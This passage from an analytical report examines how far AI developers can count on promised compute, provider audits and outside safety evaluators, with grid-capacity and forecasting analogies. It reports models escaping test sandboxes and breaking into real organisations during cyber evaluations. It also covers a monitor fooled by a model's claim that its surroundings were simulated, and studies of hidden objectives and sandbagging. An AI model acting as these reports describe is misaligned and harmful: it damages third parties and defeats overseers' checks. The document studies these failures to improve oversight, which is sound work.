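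After attestation, the strongest evidence they found was log probabilities, the model's numbers for how likely each next word was. But four of the eleven providers they surveyed in March 2025 didn't supply any. The auditor also needs its own copy of the model to check the log probabilities against, and nobody outside the company has a copy of a closed model like Claude.

Newer tests are better at finding partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) covers providers that swap the model for only 10% of requests. With 400 requests, the test caught the swap at least 70% of the time in 14 of 16 settings. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. On one set of prompts, the test caught it 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% with 400. The test almost never caught it in long answers from the developer's own platform. Most of these substitutes were different models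 rather than quantized copies, so the results don't overturn Cai's.

False alarms are still a problem. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents an audit meant to flag a different model but not an honest change of settings. It caught 78% of substitutions and flagged only 8% of small changes to the randomness of the answers. But it flagged 61% of cases where the same model was using a different amount of reasoning. A buyer would probably want to know about that change too, since less reasoning is cheaper for the provider, but couldn't accuse the provider of swapping the model.

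For closed models, the auditor has to get its reference answers from an API it trusts. *KBF* (2026), which identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge, collected its references through the marketplace OpenRouter with the provider fixed. Comparing a reseller's answers with such references can show that they differ, but not that the reference model is what the developer advertised. A buyer can at least save the answers it gets early in a long project and compare later ones with them, which would reveal a change. The same approach works for a rented tool, such as software that grades a model's answers.

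### When the provider knows the test is coming

A provider can prepare for any test it knows about. It can put its best machines and extra engineers on the acceptance run, or recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the promised model. Some preparation has lasting benefits, such as replacing a faulty cable. But a good result shows what the provider can do when it prepares, which may be better than what the buyer normally gets.

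Surprise checks help, as they did when NATO inspected air bases without warning. The buyer of a cluster can record the chips' identities at acceptance, then run attestation again on a random day to see whether the same chips are still there. The buyer can also repeat the network test. At $3 per chip-hour, a four-hour test of 1,024 chips costs about $12,000 in lost time, roughly 0.6% of a $2.2 million monthly bill. The six-day test would cost about $456,000.

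Checks on a rented model have to look like normal traffic. The auditor should use prompts from its real work, spread them over several days and send them from an ordinary account. Repeating one prompt many times, as some statistical tests do, could reveal the audit.

Providers that cooperate can offer stronger proof. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the auditor share the random numbers used to select the model's words. If the provider is honest, the auditor can then reproduce almost all of an answer with its own copy of the model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptography to check a small fraction of requests, with a reported slowdown of less than 1%. Checking every request this way would be far too slow. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier method that took 41 minutes to prove a single answer from a small image model.

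Random checks work well if each one gives a definite answer. If a provider swaps the model for 10% of requests, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one swap. If it swaps the model for 1% of requests, the auditor needs about 300 checks for the same chance. The provider must not know which requests the auditor will check until it has answered them.

Continued measurement takes even less work, because the buyer's own jobs produce the data. The buyer can log every interruption, the speed of each training step and how long the provider takes to make repairs. Schwabe's *Updates to FAR Contractor Qualifications, Protests, Quality Assurance, and Terminations* reports that the US government's guidance on its new purchasing rules also recommends moving from periodic checks to continuous monitoring. The buyer should keep these logs itself, since a provider's dashboard isn't independent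 evidence.

Testing more often also produces more false alarms. A weekly audit with a 5% false alarm rate will wrongly flag an honest provider two or three times a year, and one with a 1% rate will do so about once every two years. A buyer that gets one bad result should run a larger test before it withholds payment or accuses the provider of cheating.

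## Whether promised safety help can do the job

Outside safety help is harder to judge than rented compute. When a cluster falls short, training slows down or stops, and the buyer can see this in its logs. But the best possible result of safety help is often that nothing happens. An evaluator's report of no dangerous behaviour can look the same whether the model is safe or the evaluator missed problems through poor testing.

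The value of a clean report depends on how often the evaluator catches real faults. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a serious hidden fault and that evaluators raise no false alarms. If an evaluator that catches 80% of such faults finds nothing, the chance of a fault drops from 10% to about 2%. If the evaluator catches only 20% of them, the chance drops only to about 8%. Most developers don't know their evaluator's detection rate, because nobody has measured it.

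Testers and developers also depend on each other. Commercial testers are paid by the developers whose models they test, and nonprofits that charge nothing still need developers to give them access. Developers often need a finished evaluation before they can launch. Both gain when a test ends on time and without trouble, so neither has a strong reason to look for faults in the test itself.

### Test environments with unintended internet access

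On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

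Irregular, a testing company with offices in Israel and the United States, supplied the misconfigured environments that Anthropic's prospectus mentions. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular for the open internet connection and says neither company knew about it before the July review.

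Irregular had other customers with the same problem:

| Developer | Public since | What its models did in Irregular's tests | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, with a fourth incident in September | Entered the systems of outside organisations | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | 5 August | Reached the internet and compromised an outside organisation | Meta disclosed it |
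| OpenAI | Early August | The same, separately from the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI disclosed it |
| Google | 18 September | Entered three companies' systems in May | The Wall Street Journal reported it and Google confirmed it |

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes security researcher Matthew Mittelsteadt, who called keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". Apparently nobody had checked that they were in place. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts after a test.

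A small random sample would probably have missed the problem. Reviewers who checked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six bad ones. For a 95% chance, they would have had to check about 55,000.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from these environments, and who was responsible for reading them. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected traffic before 23 July. In a letter of 2 September, he complained that the company had not answered or told him whether the three incidents were the only ones.

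About a week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It had found the overlooked transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents as serious. The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it partly because an outsider was about to read the files.

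Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. The company says it unintentionally left internet access on. It normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but in one scenario it missed a little-known website with the same name. Such a check can also become outdated, since someone can register the name after the check.

According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That is consistent with Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Irregular adds that ordinary monitoring software is little help, because hacking exercises fill the logs with attacks even when they go as planned.

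Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its three original incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may mean that the three incidents shared one underlying mistake. But a developer that removed only the scenario with the problematic company name would have left the other two in use.

Google's case shows how little a customer may say about a failed test environment. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google's Gemini model guessed one company's password and found login details for others in public repositories. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July. Developers choosing a testing supplier that summer would have wanted to know too, but Google confirmed the incident only in September. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the incident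 because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). By Google's account, Gemini stopped before doing further damage, but it had already entered other companies' systems.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models wrote in their reasoning that the systems around them were simulated. By September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with the evidence changed, and it concluded that the models had disregarded signs that the targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment.

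Isolation would not have prevented every incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

### What Anthropic asked for before resuming

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had resumed the outside ones by 31 August, after a pause of up to five and a half weeks. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it set out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

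| Practice | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| No internet by default, and a check of the configuration before every evaluation | Irregular's environments were open without anyone noticing |
| The tested model tries to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access | OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about |
| The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution | Some models couldn't reach the fictional target and looked for others |
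| The prompt states what is in and out of bounds, as instructions | The prompts said there was no internet but set no limits on where to look |
| A monitor that knows these limits watches the run, alerts a person and ends it | The earlier incidents went unnoticed for months |

A false statement about the environment in a prompt can mislead the model. If a prompt includes "You do not have internet access" and the model finds a working connection, it has a reason to treat the connection as simulated. "You should not access the internet" is still a clear instruction even if someone has left a connection available by mistake.

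These are sensible conditions, and Anthropic says it follows them in its own tests. But it asked the evaluators to commit to them, which is another promise. It also promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its suppliers, without saying what that would involve. A developer that accepts a signed statement that the environment is sealed would repeat much the same mistake. The developer could instead run its own connection test at the start of every session and refuse to load the model if the test connects.

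The conditions can also make tests less accurate. Irregular argues that some scenarios are unrealistic without the internet, because real attackers use it. Even so, it has cut off internet access entirely until it has a new process, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Tests in the meantime will be safer but may underestimate what a model could do for a real attacker. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

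### What an evaluator needs

A contract for "independent testing" can mean almost anything. To judge whether the help is adequate, the party relying on it has to ask how many people will do the work, how long they will spend on it, what they will be allowed to see, and whether their tasks are hard enough.

Evaluators often have very little time. Irregular says that an evaluation involves at least thousands of simulations and that the company typically has 48 to 72 hours. In a hypothetical case where a person needs 10 minutes to skim each of 5,000 transcripts, the reading would take about 833 hours, or 35 people working three eight-hour days. In practice, software has to do most of the reading, and the evaluator needs evidence that the software works.

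Reviewers' access differs just as much. METR produced two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the second, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Such a review can find bad arguments in a report but not an incident that Anthropic left out.

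For a pilot study in February and March, by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The agreement for METR's investigation of the four incidents gives METR broader access. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement lasts for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend.

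The evaluator's tasks also have to be hard enough for the model. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours.

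Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that completes half of such tasks on average would complete at least four of the five about 19% of the time, and one that completes 80% on average would complete three or fewer about 26% of the time. A developer can't use these tasks to learn whether its model could carry out a month-long project, however careful METR is. Adding longer tasks is slow because METR also needs to find out how long skilled people take. It does not appear to have published a longer set since.

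An outside evaluator also becomes a target once it has access to unreleased models. In August METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models in March and had probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An initial scan of its own evaluations also found no agents hacking third parties. A developer and an outside evaluator should ask about each other's security before the developer hands over a model.

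### Testing the tester

A relying party can estimate an evaluator's detection rate by secretly adding a known problem to whatever the evaluator is examining and seeing whether the evaluator reports it. In a test environment, for example, the developer could leave open one connection to its own harmless server, with no AI model running, and see whether the supplier's check finds it.

One success is weak evidence that an evaluator can reliably find faults. If an evaluator finds all of five planted faults, the developer can be 95% confident only that the evaluator's detection rate for faults of that kind is above 55%. The bound rises to 74% with ten out of ten and 86% with twenty out of twenty. Some of the tests should contain no fault, because otherwise an evaluator that raises an alarm every time would get a perfect score.

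Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately planted a fault in a model. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers and may have biases. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They trained a version of Claude on these documents, then trained it to exploit some of the biases and hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases it had never been rewarded for using, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores.

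Four teams had three days to investigate a model without knowing its hidden aim or how it had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the training documents, tried to provoke strange behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the aim.

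The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but the evidence is weak because only one team had restricted access and the teams may have differed in skill. The teams also knew there was something to find. An evaluator hired for a routine check before a launch doesn't know that, and may stop looking sooner.

Later versions of the game had worse results. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) had AI agents investigate the same model instead of people. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

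In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors could spot models that do badly on purpose. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not reliably tell them from the honest ones. Briefly training a model on a correct answer brought out its hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

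A company can also test monitors on its real past failures, using them as the planted faults. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that can block an action while the model is working caught the behaviour reliably. But a second set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most worrying incident because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated that claim as true. An evaluator relying on that monitor would have told the developer that it found no problem.

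Anthropic's audits before release had not warned it about these problems either. It had never tried a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no permitted solution, so it built one. In this exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic already knew what it was looking for, so the exercise is weak evidence about whether its audits would catch an unfamiliar fault. Testing that would require someone else to choose the fault and keep it secret from the auditors.

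### Pledges and delivery

Governments and developers have promised outside checks several times since 2023. By December 2026 they had delivered parts of them:

| Promise | What had arrived | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release access for governments, 2023 | British and American institutes test models from several developers | Access is voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, September 2026 | Six METR employees, since October | Other evaluators have less access |
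| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI, September 2026 | A public commitment, but apparently no comparable team | Who will do it, with what access |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord, September 2026 | Signatures from six companies | How the auditors are to work |

At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. The institute later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. In November 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published their first joint test, which examined an updated version of the model. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported on the test. The institutes had enough access to find a weakness in the model's safeguards, since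 known tricks could make it answer requests it should have refused.

In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website, according to Fortune (2026). The agreements may still be in force, but a developer that had planned its launch around a government test would have needed to see the agreement itself, with dates and staff numbers.

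On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies and to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

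Companies have some reason to fear sharing confidential information with evaluators, since the same evaluator may work for several developers. But information about how a company trains or monitors its models can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. A contract seen by Reuters barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a term, what evaluators can publish depends largely on what the company calls confidential.

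Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic has to approve |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

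METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Its six embedded staff can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but a month later that partnership was still at an early stage. The promised kind of help arrived within five weeks, but from METR instead of Faculty.

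METR's embedded team of six can't look at everything. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Security companies sell audits, so Krell has an interest in larger ones, but the team's small size supports his point. METR's other staff can't help much, because the embedded team can't share its work with colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

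Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic chose the evaluators, and they still depend on it for access.

METR's record suggests that this dependence has not silenced it. In May, METR (2026) publicly judged that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October review under older terms that let Anthropic veto it, but they report that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. OpenAI, by contrast, changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль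 замість безпеки*, which cites Reuters. The researchers said their main conclusions survived, but readers can't check that without seeing the earlier draft.

The White House accord is the weakest of the four promises. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. It provides for an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also gives no clear instructions for the auditors' reviews. A company could therefore claim to have kept its word whether it hired a large team with access to its models or a small one that reads its policies. The accord doesn't guarantee auditors full independence, broad access to models or protection against retaliation, all of which more than 200 researchers have asked for in an open letter.

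## How much to count on, and when to commit

A plan needs a number even when the evidence about a promise is incomplete. Suppose a developer has promised its safety team 10,000 chips in a new cluster that should open on 1 March. Experience with earlier clusters suggests how many of them the team will be able to use. (These figures, and all the later ones about this team, are invented.)

| Stage | Share that remains | Chips |
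|---|---|---|
| Promised | | 10,000 |
| Pass the acceptance test | 95% | 9,500 |
| Working at any given time | 92% | 8,740 |
| Not moved to paying customers | 80% | 6,992 |

If the cluster opens on time, the team should plan on about 7,000 chips. Each percentage has to apply to the chips left after the previous stage. If the 92% already accounted for chips that fail the acceptance test, the team would subtract those chips twice. In the table, the team loses 1,748 chips to reallocation, more than to the other two stages together, so negotiating a written rule about priority would help it more than better hardware.

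The cluster may also open late. If it has a 70% chance of opening on time, the team will have either about 7,000 chips on 1 March or none. The average is 4,894, but a team that needs 4,500 would still have none three times in ten. A team whose plan has to work nine times in ten can't count on any of these chips.

Averages are much more useful when a resource comes from many providers. If the team got 100 chips from each of 100 providers, each with an independent 70% chance of being on time, the average would still be 4,894. But about nine times in ten, at least 64 of the providers would deliver on time, so the team could count on roughly 4,475 chips. Grid operators have relied on this effect for decades.

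### How a grid derates its power plants

PJM runs the grid in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. It pays the owners of power plants to be ready when customers need electricity, and it has to decide how much of each plant to count. A plant's installed capacity is what it can physically produce, normally its summer rating, while its unforced capacity is what the owner can sell, as PJM (2020) explains. ESAI Power quotes the traditional formula from PJM's glossary:

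- Unforced capacity = installed capacity × (1 − forced-outage rate)

The forced-outage rate is the chance that a plant has broken down, wholly or partly, when the grid needs it. A 1,000-megawatt plant with a 5% rate counts as 950 megawatts.

The formula works well if plants break down for unrelated reasons, but in December 2022 many failed because of the same storm, Elliott. PJM went into 23 December with about 158,000 megawatts of capacity and expected demand to peak at about 127,000. By the next morning about 47,000 megawatts of capacity was unavailable. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) puts the forced-outage rate at 24%, about five times the usual winter rate of 4.7%. The cold also raised demand, which peaked about 9,000 megawatts above the forecast on the 23rd.

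PJM had roughly 1,400 generating units. If each had failed independently at the usual rate, about 66 would have been out at once, and hardly ever more than 100. A rate of 24% is equivalent to nearly 340. (The units differ in size, so the comparison is rough.)

The cold froze equipment and cut the gas supply. PJM had assumed that Appalachian gas wells would lose 2 to 3 billion cubic feet a day, but they lost about 10 billion. Across all the grids the storm hit, 1,702 units had 3,565 outages, reductions or failed starts, according to Power Magazine. Investigators blamed freezing and fuel for 55% of these and mechanical or electrical faults for 41%. The mechanical and electrical faults also became more common below freezing, so logging them as ordinary breakdowns would have hidden their link to the cold.

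PJM had checked its plants before the winter, mostly by asking the owners. Ninety-nine per cent of the owners confirmed that they had completed a cold-weather checklist. PJM recommended a test run for plants that had been idle, but didn't require one. During the storm, 70.5% of the units that had not run in the previous four weeks had a forced outage. FERC, the federal energy regulator, found that nearly 80% of the units that failed across the region did so at temperatures above their documented operating minimums. For 92% of the forced outages, PJM had less than an hour's notice or found out only afterwards.

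PJM could also pay customers to use less electricity in an emergency, an arrangement called demand response. The companies that manage these customers estimated that the customers could cut 4,336 megawatts on 23 December and about 7,400 on the 24th, but the actual cuts were about 1,100 and 2,400. Some customers may already have been using little power, which would have left less to switch off.

PJM did not cut off any customers, but it had to run plants above their normal limits, reduce exports and ask the public to save power. The plants that failed faced about $1.8 billion in penalties, or 83% of what they had earned from capacity payments that year, according to Utility Dive. The owners challenged the penalties. Penalties that large are a far stronger incentive than most compute contracts contain, yet they did not keep equipment from freezing.

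### What PJM changed

The old formula gave an outage on a mild April day the same weight as one in a blizzard. It also left out the risk of many plants failing together, as another Power Magazine article explains. In January 2024 the regulator accepted a new method, and Troutman Energy Report lists correlated outages, especially in cold weather, first among the reasons.

PJM now simulates its whole system under many combinations of weather and breakdowns, finds the hours when supply would run short, and rates each type of plant by how much adding a little more of it would reduce the shortage. According to Graf, in *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM*, it estimates breakdowns by sorting the weather since June 2012 into bands and looking at how many plants failed in each. It also moves extreme days to other days of the week, because Winter Storm Elliott hit on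 a holiday weekend and the next such storm might come on an ordinary weekday.

Suppose a gas plant is out of action 5% of the time over the year but 25% of the time in the coldest hours. The old formula would count 95% of its capacity. If all the shortages come in the coldest hours, the new method would count roughly 75%.

The safety team could make the same correction. Its estimate that it keeps 80% of its working chips after reallocation is an average over the year, but it needs the chips in the weeks before a launch, when other teams want them too. If it usually keeps only half in those weeks, it should plan on 4,370 chips, not 6,992.

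PJM publishes its new ratings by type of plant. They come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction*, PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* and PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*:

| Type | 2025/26 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Coal | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| Gas, combined cycle | 79% | 78% | 75% |
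| Gas turbine | 62% | 67% | 59% |
| Gas turbine that can also burn oil | 79% | 79% | 76% |
| Demand response | 76% | 91% | 90% |

In the latest ratings, a gas turbine with a second fuel is rated 17 percentage points higher than one without, because it can keep running when the gas supply fails. The 90% rating for demand response is harder to accept, because on 24 December 2022 demand response delivered about a third of what its managers had estimated. The rules may have improved, but a planner would want to see demand response come close to 90% in a winter emergency.

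The ratings also change considerably from year to year. The rating for gas turbines fell from 67% to 59% between one auction and the next. In the July 2026 auction, the capacity on offer rose by 3,447 megawatts, while new and upgraded plants supplied only about 525, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Much of the rise came from higher ratings for existing plants. The auction still ended 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's target. In FERC's case file, one objector calls the method a "black box" and complains that PJM can revise a plant's value again shortly before the year begins. A safety team that derates its provider should expect the same complaint, and can answer much of it by showing its data and arithmetic.

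Some evidence suggests that PJM also prepares differently now. In January 2026 it asked turbine owners about their fuel and placed staff at turbine sites to help them start, according to PJM (2026). When another storm, Fern, arrived later that month, PJM scheduled plants early because it was unsure of its supply, according to Romero Luna's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), a report for the grid's market monitor. Outages on the Sunday of the storm were 21,000 megawatts, according to the Ohio Manufacturers’ Association's *‘Real Questions About Winter Performance’ as Cold Triggers Power Plant Outages* (2026). That is less than half of the Elliott figure, but the two storms were not equally sudden or severe, so PJM's preparations may explain only part of the difference.

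### Forecasting from what happened to similar promises

An estimate like the team's 70% usually comes from the project's own schedule, which lists the remaining tasks and adds up how long each should take. Such schedules tend to be too optimistic because they leave out problems nobody has thought of yet.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, promoted an alternative called reference class forecasting, which builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster finds a group of similar finished projects, looks at how they turned out, places the new project within that range, and only then adjusts for anything unusual about it. The past results already include delays that surprised earlier builders, so the forecaster doesn't have to predict each possible surprise.

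The method also lets a planner choose how much risk to accept. In 2004, Flyvbjerg helped write guidance for Britain's transport ministry, based on the record of past projects. Planners were to add 40% to the estimated cost of a railway if they could accept an even chance of going over budget, and 57% if they wanted that chance to be one in five. A developer could do the same with delays. If half of comparable clusters opened within one month of their promised date and 90% within five months, a developer who needs 90% confidence has to allow for a five-month delay.

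Choosing comparable cases is the hard part. Much of the disagreement about how often allies keep their promises and how many data centres are late comes from this choice. A large group gives a steadier figure but includes cases unlike the one at hand, while a small group of close matches can give a misleading figure by chance.

Suppose the safety team found 20 clusters that had reached the same stage as its own, with chips on order and a signed power agreement, and 14 of them (70%) opened on time. Even if all 20 were perfect matches for the team's cluster, the true on-time rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

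Now suppose the provider had built four earlier clusters and opened all of them on time. That record should raise the estimate, but four successes don't justify 100%. The team could treat the wider group as if it were ten earlier promises by this provider, seven of them kept. Adding the four real ones makes 11 out of 14, or 79%. The choice of ten is a judgement, and a weight of five promises would give 83%, while 20 would give 75%. In the rest of the example the provider has no record of its own, so the figure stays at 70%.

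A few rules make it harder to choose the cases that give the desired answer. The team should decide what belongs in the group before it looks at the results. It should compare opening dates with the date first promised, because revised dates can hide delays. It should also look for cancelled or quietly dropped projects, which tend to disappear from lists of data centres.

### When to commit

Whether 70% is good enough depends on what the team stands to gain and lose. The team has a booking on older machines, which it must give up if it relies on the new cluster. Compared with keeping the booking, switching saves $5 million if the cluster opens on time and costs $20 million if it opens late, because the team then has to buy compute at the last minute and the launch slips.

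With G for the gain if delivery comes, L for the loss if it fails, and p for the probability of delivery:

- Average result of relying = p × G − (1 − p) × L
- This is above zero when p is greater than L ÷ (G + L)

Here L is four times G, so the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. At 70%, the team would lose $2.5 million on average by committing, so it should keep the old booking for now.

The threshold falls as the loss from failure (L) shrinks relative to the gain from success (G). It is 90% if L is nine times G, 50% if they are equal, and 20% if L is a quarter of G. Reserving Emergent's vaccine plant could therefore make sense even though counting on its doses did not, because L was much larger in the second decision.

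People tend to set L too low. It should include losses to everyone affected, such as the model's users, not only the decision-maker. The rule also works only if the developer can absorb an occasional bad result and make up for it over many decisions. If one failure could bankrupt the company or cause irreversible harm, a good average result is not enough, and the company should require a higher probability or look for a way to reduce L.

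### What a check is worth

Before it decides, the team could pay an independent engineer to visit the site and test a sample of the chips. Suppose that 90% of providers who are going to deliver on time would pass this check, and so would 20% of those who are not. Out of 100 clusters like this one:

- 70 will open on time, and 63 of these pass
- 30 will not, and 6 of these pass
- 63 of the 69 that pass will therefore open on time, or 91%

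If the cluster passes, the chance of an on-time opening rises to 91%, which is above the threshold, and the team can commit. If it fails, the chance drops to 23% and the team keeps its old booking. The average gain from checking first is 0.63 × G − 0.06 × L. When L is four times G, that is 0.39G, or $1.95 million. Without the check, the team would not commit and would gain nothing, so it should pay up to $1.95 million for the check, including the cost of any delay it causes.

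A pass also changes how many chips a cautious plan can include. A plan that needs 90% confidence could count on none at 70%, but it can count on 6,992 at 91%. If 25% of the late providers would pass instead of 20%, the result drops to 89% and the plan can again count on none. A planner should not treat a result this close to the 90% threshold as settled.

The same check is worth different amounts depending on what the team believed beforehand:

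| Chance before the check | After a pass | After a fail | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 8% | 0 |
| 70% | 91% | 23% | 0.39G |
| 85% | 96% | 41% | 0.395G |
| 95% | 99% | 70% | 0.065G |

A check is worth paying for only when some result would change the decision. If the team starts at 40% confidence, even a pass leaves it below the 80% it needs to commit, so it would keep its old booking whatever the engineer found. At 85% it would commit without the check, but a bad result would stop it, so the check is still valuable.

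A check that nearly everyone passes is therefore of little use here. If 99% of on-time providers and 90% of late ones can pass, a pass raises the chance of on-time delivery only from 70% to 72%. PJM's winter checklist is probably such a check, since almost every owner completed it and a quarter of the generating fleet still failed.

The 90% and 20% also need evidence. The team can check how many past clusters that opened late would have passed the same inspection at the same stage. If it adds a second check, the two should look at different things. Passing a second, equally accurate and independent inspection would raise the estimate from 91% to 98%, but having a second engineer read the same construction schedule would add almost nothing.

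### Two providers with the same weakness

The team could instead get a second provider to promise the same number of chips. If each provider has a 70% chance of being on time and their delays are independent, both will be late 9% of the time. At least one will therefore deliver on time 91% of the time, which is as good as passing the check. Relying on the chips would then yield $2.75 million on average, so the team could pay up to that amount for the second promise. Under a take-or-pay contract it might well have to pay more, since it would owe money for both clusters if both arrived.

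Now suppose that both providers are waiting for the same model of chip, and that there is a 20% chance of a shortage that would delay both. Each still has a 70% chance overall, so each must have an 87.5% chance when there is no shortage:

- Both late without a shortage: 12.5% × 12.5% = about 1.6%
- At least one on time: 80% × 98.4% = about 79%

The second provider now falls just short of the threshold. The team would lose about $0.3 million on average by relying on the pair, even if the second promise were free. Adding more providers with the same weakness cannot bring the chance above 80%, because the shortage would stop them all.

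The team can find shared weaknesses by listing what each provider needs, including its chips, grid connection, fuel, lender and main subcontractors, and marking anything that appears on more than one list. A company that rents out older chips in another region may be a better second provider than a faster one that is waiting for the same shipment as the first. Some connections will stay hidden, as Boeing learned about its suppliers' suppliers, so it is safer to assume some shared risk than none.

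### Committing in stages

The team can commit in stages. This helps because the later, more expensive steps can wait for better evidence. Splitting the commitment does little by itself, because giving up half of the old booking roughly halves both the gain and the loss and leaves the threshold at 80%.

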